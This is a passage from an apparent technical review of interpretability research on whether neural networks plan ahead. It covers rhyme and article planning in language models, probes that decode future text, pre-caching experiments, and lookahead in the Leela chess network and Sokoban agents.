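Jacopin also failed to redirect the rhyme with six other methods, including steering vectors and patching. The steering and patching failures may not contradict Maar and colleagues, because those attempts targeted the end of the prompt rather than the last word of the line that set the rhyme. They also had to make one target word the model's top prediction, which is harder than changing the rhyme family.

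*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet. The model's second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met the study's conditions for planning, and features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step. They seemed to combine cues about sound and compulsion from the phrase "had to grab". This is a single poem, and the study's features may have missed a plan, as the transcoder for Claude may have. Still, the result is consistent with Jacopin's finding for the same small model.

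### Does the line lead to the rhyme?

A model could retrieve the rhyme from the first line early enough to shape the words of the second. This would be backward planning even if the line break played no part. Ma and Rui's patching experiments can't detect this, because they counted only final rhymes, not changes to the words before them.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planned rhymes in Qwen3 models using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". The larger models' attribution graphs mostly showed them looking back to the first line for the rhyme. A model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed attention to the end of the first line, from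 which the model retrieved the rhyming sound.

The researchers then reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strongly activated the rhyme features from a different couplet. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a later word. But the features they altered represent the sound at the end of a line the model has already read, so the objection about memory applies here too.

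The test for backward planning compared second lines written with and without steering. The steered model completed each line after its last word was removed. If the lines written with steering had led towards the new rhyme, the model should have been better at finishing them with that rhyme. It did no better with them than with the original lines.

This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' result, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which pushed the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever the second line said, so a slight effect of the wording could easily go unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving the wording as the only clue, so their test can detect a weaker effect. Hanna and Ameisen's test measures whether the wording gives any further help when the model already has the rhyme. Both results can be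 correct if small models shape their lines slightly to fit the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had an active feature for a specific rhyme word shortly before a set phrase containing that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". They also used features like this to steer models on the openings of 100 simple stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But few outputs made sense while both containing the word and adapting to it, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the steering.

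Whether small models plan therefore depends largely on what counts as a plan. There is good evidence that the rhyme influences some of the words before it, even in models with a billion parameters. The evidence that a model chooses a specific word a whole line ahead is strong for some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets, suggestive for Gemma 3 27B and absent for the smallest models. Researchers could test both the choice of word and how soon it takes effect by steering a model between two words with the same rhyme, then cutting off the lines it writes at earlier and earlier points. Even a positive result would show planning over only a short distance, because the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

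### Articles, verbs and code

The clearest backward planning in open models covers a single word, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example of "an accountant". Of the Qwen3 models they studied, only the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, got none right, and accuracy rose steadily across the sizes in between.

Not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar test, the models read that four of five dogs had left, and had to continue "Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they didn't use that result to choose the verb and still produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

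Much of the "accountant" feature's effect on the probability of "an" normally passes through other features, including some that specifically promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the feature while holding all the others fixed, and the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they also found features for the coming number.

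Maar and colleagues found that steering a model from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart" made it use "an" less and "a" more in all 23 models they tested. This is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen3 models, because a model can change how often it uses an article without reliably choosing the right one. Their prompts also began with two worked examples, one for each article.

This evidence has a confound, however, because every pair of nouns contained one that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the steering vector could carry information about the article itself. Steering might then change the article directly rather than through a planned noun. A small experiment with verbs shows that this can happen. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B how many objects were left after some were lost, and steered it from questions whose answer was 1 towards questions whose answer was 3.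 The verb changed to "are" 53% of the time, but the number never changed to 3.

Steering the other way gave better evidence, though from very few cases. On one question about lost keys, the model switched to "is" 93% of the time and answered 1 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered 1, so the vector must have carried information about the answer as well as the verb. But across all the test questions of this kind, the verb changed only 9.4% of the time. With ten test questions, that one question would account for nearly the whole average.

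Planning of this sort occurs in programming as well as grammar. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined 60 short programming exercises that a post-trained Gemma-2-2B had solved. A feature counted as planning only if it affected both a later token and the tokens leading up to it, and if the later token disappeared from the program when the researchers subtracted the feature. Tokens already in the prompt didn't count. The study found planning in 13 exercises and improvisation in 11, but could not classify the other 36.

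In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. Features pointing to "1" were already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The comma depends on what follows it, much as "an" depends on "accountant".

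These features are less clearly plans. The study describes three exercises in detail. In this one and one other, the earliest such feature was in the model's first layer, where the network has done very little processing. In that other exercise, the feature was at the word "find" in the task description, so subtracting it may have disturbed how the model read the task. The third exercise is more convincing. A feature for "sort" became active in layer 17, just before the model wrote "digits", the name of the list it was about to sort. Without that feature, the model started a different program that never put the digits in order.

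The researchers also ran the base version of the model on the 24 exercises they had classified. The base model solved all 11 where the post-trained model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it had planned. In one failure, features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign were active, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right formula. So the base model could plan, but sometimes towards the wrong token. The post-trained model was bound to do better overall because the researchers had chosen exercises it could solve.

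### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models plan more. Larger Qwen3 models were better at choosing "an" and easier to steer to a new rhyme. Maar and colleagues' measures of planning generally rose with size and were usually higher after post-training. Ma and Rui found that a probe at the line break outperformed one at the next token by 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model and by 0.38 in the largest. The difference was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

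Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because a model must represent the later word and also learn how to prepare for it in each kind of text. Planning used different mechanisms for articles and couplets, so learning one did not provide the other. Ordinary pretraining may also do little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning on its own output, however, the model has to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen offer this as a reason to expect more planning in models trained that way, but they did not test it.

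Next-token training alone can produce at least some of this machinery. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break worked in both the base and post-trained versions. This fits the earlier argument that lookahead helps a model predict text.

Model size doesn't fully explain the results. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in these studies, shows no causal use of the line break, but the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Jacopin proposes that the number of layers matters, because rhyme words appeared briefly in the middle of the 16-layer Llama model and then faded, but lasted to the output in the 26-layer Gemma model. However, these two models also differ in many other ways. Depth can't explain the line-break result either, since Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Gemma-3-27B has 62. Nobody has identified what makes the Gemma models different.

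Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates a planned rhyme in a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Written descriptions of the model's activations show it preparing to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word. The descriptions come from a method that Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) call a natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

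This method doesn't need a feature for every possible word, so it might help to explain the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no plan. But the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes include details that are not in the text, and its researchers look for recurring themes and check them against other methods before relying on them. A description that mentions "rabbit" is the same kind of evidence as a successful probe, and doesn't show that the model uses the word to write the line.

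## How much future text can be read from a language model

In the rhyme experiments, researchers look for a single word and know in advance where it will appear. Other researchers have tried to decode whatever the model will write, from the next few tokens up to a whole response. They claim to find lookahead much longer than a line of verse, but most of their studies rely on probes, and text is often predictable enough for a probe to succeed even if the model has prepared nothing.

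### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the activations at a single token reveal about the tokens after the next one. It uses GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the question is whether the activations at "in" already reveal "York".

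Linear probes recovered the token after next about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guessed each token from the one before it, based on how often pairs of tokens occur together. The researchers raised this to just over 48% by copying the activations from one layer into an unrelated run of the same model, after a short prefix that they had trained to draw out later tokens. With this method, accuracy fell only slowly for the two tokens that followed.

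Two features of the experiment make this result look stronger than it is. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it could use "New" as well as the copied activations to produce "York". The experiment also covered only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% where it was less than 30% confident.

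Later studies also find that probes can predict only a short way ahead. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models during chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. The probes could predict further ahead only in tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

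*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had models generate a series of random samples. Information about later samples fell steeply with distance but increased as the model's own output accumulated. Eventually, a probe could explain nearly all the variation in one model's future tokens. The paper interprets this as the model settling on a plan. A simpler possibility is that the series had become regular enough for the probe to extrapolate, as in the earlier example of a model counting in twos.

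### Stored for later, or useful anyway

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two possible explanations for why a probe can recover later text, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is no use there but will help later. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token happen to be useful later too.

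Their test changes how a model is trained. Ordinary training adds up the prediction errors at all positions and adjusts the weights to reduce the total, L. The error at position j, written ℓ_j, depends on what the network computed at position j and at every earlier position. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is therefore a double sum:

∇L = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_i ℓ_j

Here ∇_i ℓ_j measures how the error at position j responds when the weights change only at position i. The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i adjust earlier computation to help later predictions, which encourages pre-caching.

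Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to be more useful for later predictions. If an ordinary model predicts better than a myopic one, the difference measures the benefit of pre-caching. The informal experiment on eight transformers described earlier used a similar restriction.

They first tried this on an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and the result of a coin flip. On tails it must output x. On heads it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network would struggle to compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the output at that position doesn't use it.

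The ordinary model learned to pre-cache the sines. A linear probe found sin(10x) in its activations right after the first layer, and the probe could not have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. With a coin that landed heads 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model pre-cached even when heads came up only 1% of the time, which leaves about 90% of the sines unused (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

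The results for natural language were very different. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not use activations from earlier positions. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. In a further test, they trained a model only to predict the next token, giving it the ordinary model's activations for earlier positions. Its error was 3.26, which suggests that helping later positions raises the ordinary model's error at each position by only about 0.02.

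Breadcrumbs explain most of what a small language model carries forward. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, and Wu and colleagues consider it non-negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. They retrained those models from existing checkpoints, again on 64-token passages, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer distances.

This weakens the argument that, because capacity is limited, a network would represent the future only if the future mattered to what it does. Breadcrumbs take up no extra capacity, so a probe can find information about later text even in a network that uses none of its capacity to prepare for that text.

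### Attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, claim a much longer reach. They argue that when a model has read a prompt but written nothing, its activations already encode features of the entire response. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict six attributes:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution
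- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the chat-trained models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual values, and the probes for the other four attributes clearly beat random guessing. The probes also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probe.

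Hanna and Ameisen, who hold that planning requires causal evidence, repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. The model read the first sentence of a story and had to continue it with a sentence introducing a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, their probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, similar to the original result. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the original animal didn't change.

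They also saw little sign of backward planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" would suit many other animals.

The intervention changed only one position, so the model could still choose an animal by attending to the story's first sentence. It might also have stored a choice at an earlier token, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model picks the animal late. It does show that the activations the probe relied on had little effect on the choice. Perhaps the probe learned which animals tend to go with which kinds of opening.

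### Why predictable text misleads a probe

Dong and colleagues had each model choose its most probable token at every step, so the prompt completely determined the response. Anyone with the prompt and a copy of the model could, in principle, work out every attribute of the response. Activations that preserve the prompt well contain the same information, even if the model has not started to prepare an answer. It is more useful to test whether an attribute is easier to predict from the activations than from the words of the prompt.

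A probe can predict the length of an answer from how the model represents the question, without detecting a plan for the answer. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem, for example, usually gets a longer answer than a question about a date. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) applies a probe to the activations of a small model that has read a problem, and predicts how many tokens other models will spend on it. The small model will never write those answers, so its activations can't contain plans for them. On one set of programming problems, the probe still explained about 75% of the variation in length that the other models' answers had in common, but only 41% of the variation in how the models differed.

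Researchers use several baselines to check what a probe has learned. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of a response remain, and compared them with a constant guess at the median and a simple countdown. This comparison can show that a probe has learned only the typical length of a response, but not that it has learned which questions get long answers. Researchers need a baseline that uses the text to detect that. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) tried to predict whether a chain of thought would succeed, and trained BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text, to make the same prediction from the words alone.

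The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with several baselines that saw only the prompt. The probe beat the best baseline by at most about 3 percentage points when predicting whether an answer would be correct, which was within the noise. It beat the best baseline by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper attributes this difference to refusal being the model's own decision, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. Correctness was one of Dong and colleagues' six attributes, and beating random guessing on it is a weak test.

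Even if a probe on a language model predicts the model's response better than a text classifier does, the model may only be extracting more from the prompt than the classifier. A stricter baseline would be a probe on a different language model reading the same prompt. If both probes predicted the response equally well, the information they used would probably be about the prompt, not about a plan specific to the model that writes the response.

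### The coming paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of reconstructing Llama-3.2-3B's next paragraph from its activations at the paragraph break. In the first, they copied the activations into a fresh run with no other text and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises a passage's meaning. They then used a separate decoder to turn the embedding into text.

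The table shows how similar each reconstruction was to the actual paragraph. The scores compare text embeddings, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Information available | Mean similarity |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations at the break, continued by the model | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph, continued by the model | 0.50 |
| Activations at the break, converted to a text embedding | 0.55 |
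| All the preceding text, continued by the model | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. This figure measures how much information they held, not how far ahead it reached, since a few opening words can reveal the topic of a whole paragraph. Most of the recovered information was about topic. With the embedding method, 76% of reconstructions were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details backed by supporting facts. The model's own continuations did worse on topic (43%) and better on detail (15%).

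An article usually stays on its subject, so a probe could predict the topic of later text from the topic so far. Pochinkov and colleagues ran a better test on Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that asked for one paragraph on each of two unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They generated continuations from activations at different tokens and measured how similar these were to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity averaged 0.12 before the break between paragraphs, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

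The second topic was in the prompt, but the method recovered almost none of it until the first paragraph had ended. Earlier activations might hold it in a form this method can't recover. Still, the result suggests that the model retrieves the next topic when it needs it, much as the Qwen3 models retrieved a rhyme near the end of a line.

The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the entire document from activations just after the prompt. They recovered at least a loosely related subject in 61% of cases, but at least minimal detail in only 24%. The prompts already specified a title and the topics to cover, so the activations could reveal the subject even if the model had no plan.

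### Measuring shared information

A probe's score also depends on how powerful the probe is and how hard its target is to predict. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe for each target by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

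The sum runs over all pairs of values of A and B. If A and B are independent, each logarithm is zero, so the total is zero. If A and B each have two equally likely values and always match, the total is one bit.

Activations are too detailed for this calculation, so the researchers trained a network to compress them into a limited set of codes. One code summarised everything the model had computed before it produced any output. Another summarised the final-layer activations that determine a particular later token. The researchers then calculated the probabilities in the formula by counting how often each pair of codes occurred together.

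The researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks and measured how much information a model's early computation shared with later tokens. When a model continued strings from an invented grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the model read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote out a route from start to goal, and the shared information stayed high along the route. On short routes, early computation shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal.

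The information fades quickly in the grammar task but persists in the route task. The paper describes this as a longer horizon, but the routes had only four or six points, including both ends, so the last point measured was closer in tokens than the tenth token in the grammar task. The paper also scales the figures separately for each task, so they can't be compared directly.

Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model solved the problem, its early computation shared more information with the correct route it didn't take than with the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, it shared 7.6 times as much on short routes and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The model had apparently begun to distinguish correct routes from the decoy before writing a route. Training models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent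 difference.

This method still can't distinguish a plan from a predictable answer. The list of connections determines which routes are correct, so any good summary of the list will share information with those routes. Mutual information also doesn't show whether the early computation caused the later choice. Testing that would take an intervention.

### Distance in tokens and in time

Researchers can read further ahead when they want less detail. In ordinary text, they can recover particular words only a few tokens ahead, but they can recover a topic for a paragraph and a rough length for a response of hundreds of tokens. The four story events in Jung and colleagues' study span roughly 220 to 660 tokens, assuming about four characters per token, but the same type of event could be written in many different ways.

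The causal evidence is also weakest at the longest distances. Interventions on rhymes change words about eight tokens later, while the one intervention on the animal probe mostly failed. Broad attributes of a text can plausibly be predicted hundreds of tokens ahead, but these studies don't show that models use this information to determine their output.

Distance in tokens doesn't indicate distance in calendar time, as the earlier example of a loan due in 2055 showed. In the experiment on Mayan architecture, the upcoming paragraph that researchers decoded was about the distant past. To find out how far ahead in time a model represents events, researchers would have to look for its representations of dates and durations.

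## Networks that play chess and Sokoban

Next-token training doesn't reward any particular outcome later in a text, so it is hard to say how far ahead a language model would need to look. This is easier in games, where the rules determine what can follow each move and the developers choose the reward and often a discount factor. Researchers can therefore compare how far ahead a trained network looks with how far ahead the outcomes that shaped its training were. They can also usually compute the best line of play, so they know what a probe should find.

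Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. It is useful to compare with chess because a network's lookahead can cover most of its route to the end of a Sokoban level, whereas a chess win can lie far beyond the network's lookahead.

### Choosing chess positions that need lookahead

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network receives a single position and gives each legal move a probability, so any lookahead has to happen inside one pass through its 15 layers.

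Leela's network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens, with separate activations for each square. Unlike in a language model, information can pass between any two squares in either direction. The network calculates a move's score from the final activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers therefore hypothesized that they could find information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

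In studies of Leela, each player's turn counts as a separate move. If White is about to play, White's choice is move 1, Black's reply is move 2, and White's follow-up is move 3.

Strong human players can handle many positions by rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where these would fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They dropped every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also dropped those that Leela itself got wrong, because there was no reason to expect Leela to represent the correct line in them. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

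The results therefore cover only hard positions that Leela gets right. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, move 2 lands on the same square as move 1, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. The evidence for lookahead is weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

### How move 3 affects move 1

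In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, the activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight never goes to h4.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made an altered position by changing a single piece or square, and kept only changes that had a large effect on Leela's output but a small one on the weaker network's. They then replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect using the log odds of the correct move, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other moves.

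In layer 10, patching the square where move 3 lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where move 1 lands, which obviously matter. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

The square where move 2 lands had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that the opponent's reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make move 1 look any worse.

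The twelfth attention head in layer 12 carries much of the information from h4 to g6, where Leela uses it to score the knight move. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. One of these weights carries information from move 3's square to move 1's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

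Other heads follow the rules for how pieces move. Knight heads, for example, attend to squares a knight's jump away. Jenner and colleagues found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks, out of 360 in total. In puzzles where the best line continued after move 3, they blocked information from leaving move 3's square through the heads for the piece that had moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A network that only marked the square as important should not have needed this information, so Leela seems to work out some of the consequences of move 3 before it plays move 1.

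In the best-known result, a probe applied after layer 12 was given the square where move 1 lands and identified the square where move 3 would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy depends on what the network learned in training. The 92% figure applies only to the selected puzzles, each of which has one best line that Leela has already found the start of. The interventions, rather than the probe, show that Leela uses this information.

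In this case, a representation of a later move shapes an earlier one, as in backward planning, but there is no forward planning. The version of Leela in these experiments takes only the current position as input and starts from scratch after each move, so nothing it represented before move 1 can directly cause it to play move 3. It has to compute move 3 again when it reaches that position.

### Seven moves ahead, and more than one line

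In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for moves 5 and 7 with the same tools. Probe accuracy was lower for more distant moves, and for move 7 it was only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Patching move 7's square had a small but measurable effect. Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and that this is near its limit. The count starts with the move Leela is about to make, so move 7 is Leela's fourth move.

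The head that carries information from move 3 to move 1 also carries it from moves 5 and 7. The effect is strongest when one side moves to a square, the other side captures there, and the next move goes to a different square. This holds whether the sequence occurs in moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5, which suggests that Leela has learned a mechanism it can reuse at different distances. But a mechanism tied to a particular arrangement of squares could also be elaborate pattern matching, and Cruz can't rule that out.

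Jenner and colleagues had examined only the best line and left open whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Patching the square where one candidate would land made the other more probable, which is unsurprising because the two moves compete for the same probability. But patching the square for one candidate's *follow-up* often had the same effect. Leela therefore seems to represent what comes after both candidates, and this affects which one it plays. These results come from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

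### Lookahead that Leela overrides

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by checking how Leela ranked moves at every layer. For each layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at a middle or late layer, but a different move ranked first at the end.

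They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, and compared them with 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This ensured that Leela could find the rest of the winning line after the correct first move.

The researchers then repeated the earlier experiments. The square where move 3 lands again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight between move 3 and move 1 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In some puzzles, patching had detected lookahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of these, the correct move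 no longer ranked first after that weight was removed.

This is good evidence that lookahead supported the correct move and that something later outweighed it. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final MLP could have displaced it.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play is responsible. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. To measure the preference, they took formulas for qualities such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine. For each layer they calculated

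Σ π(m) · Δc(m), summed over all legal moves m

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to a move and Δc(m) is how much the move would change the quality in question. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered Leela against this shift. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the activations that most increased its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its score on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering with random vectors had much less effect.

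The steering result gives only limited support to their explanation. The vector makes bold moves more likely, and most of these puzzles have bold solutions, so it could recover many of them whatever caused the override. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The experiments provide stronger evidence that Leela's final choice can go against its lookahead than they do about why this happens.

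The override seems to happen because a preference that works well in ordinary games carries over to positions where it fails. The training objective doesn't explain it. Leela's training adjusts its move probabilities to match how often the search program explores each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would have taught Leela to play the solution, but they probably never came up in training.

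Leela also has a value head, a second output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The researchers got these ratings by running the network separately on each position, so the ratings don't show that Leela compared the positions while choosing. The results still show that a network can represent a good future, be able to recognise it as good, and choose something else. Finding both lookahead and accurate evaluation in a network therefore doesn't establish that they determine its choice.

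### Plans in Sokoban

In the standard version of Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that uses a DRC, a type of network Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It keeps separate activations for each square of the grid and carries them over to the next move, so unlike Leela it can keep a plan between moves. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search program.

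Bush and colleagues trained probes on the activations at each square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers form routes for the agent and routes from boxes to targets. Because these routes can be partly predicted from the layout of the walls, the researchers also trained similar probes on the picture of the board alone, and those did far worse.

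To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They made 25 levels in which the agent itself could take either route and 25 in which a box could, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each kind. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it normally would not take.

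| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Box takes long route |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| 3, with random vectors | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In their examples, new arrows appear along the whole route, which suggests that the intervention changed the plan and not just the next step.

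Bush and colleagues also found that the routes marked by the arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they joined up. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method of finding a path by working from both ends. If a route turned out to be blocked, the arrows shifted to another one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start of a level, the arrows better matched its later actions.

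"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" defines a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Its probes and interventions provide strong evidence that the Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples in which it abandoned a bad route, and these don't show what made the route count as bad.

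### Fifty steps ahead on hard levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection. A probe correctly identified the direction of at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Editing the activations to change one of these arrows made the agent push the box in the new direction 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, that push would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. An arrow therefore doesn't determine the agent's move by itself. The researchers had changed only the arrow at the box's current square, and the rest of the plan still pointed elsewhere.

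The agent also tends to walk in loops early in a level without touching a box. This wastes moves, but the arrows improve faster during the loops than at comparable times outside them. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers conclude that the agent has learned to walk in circles to get more time to compute.

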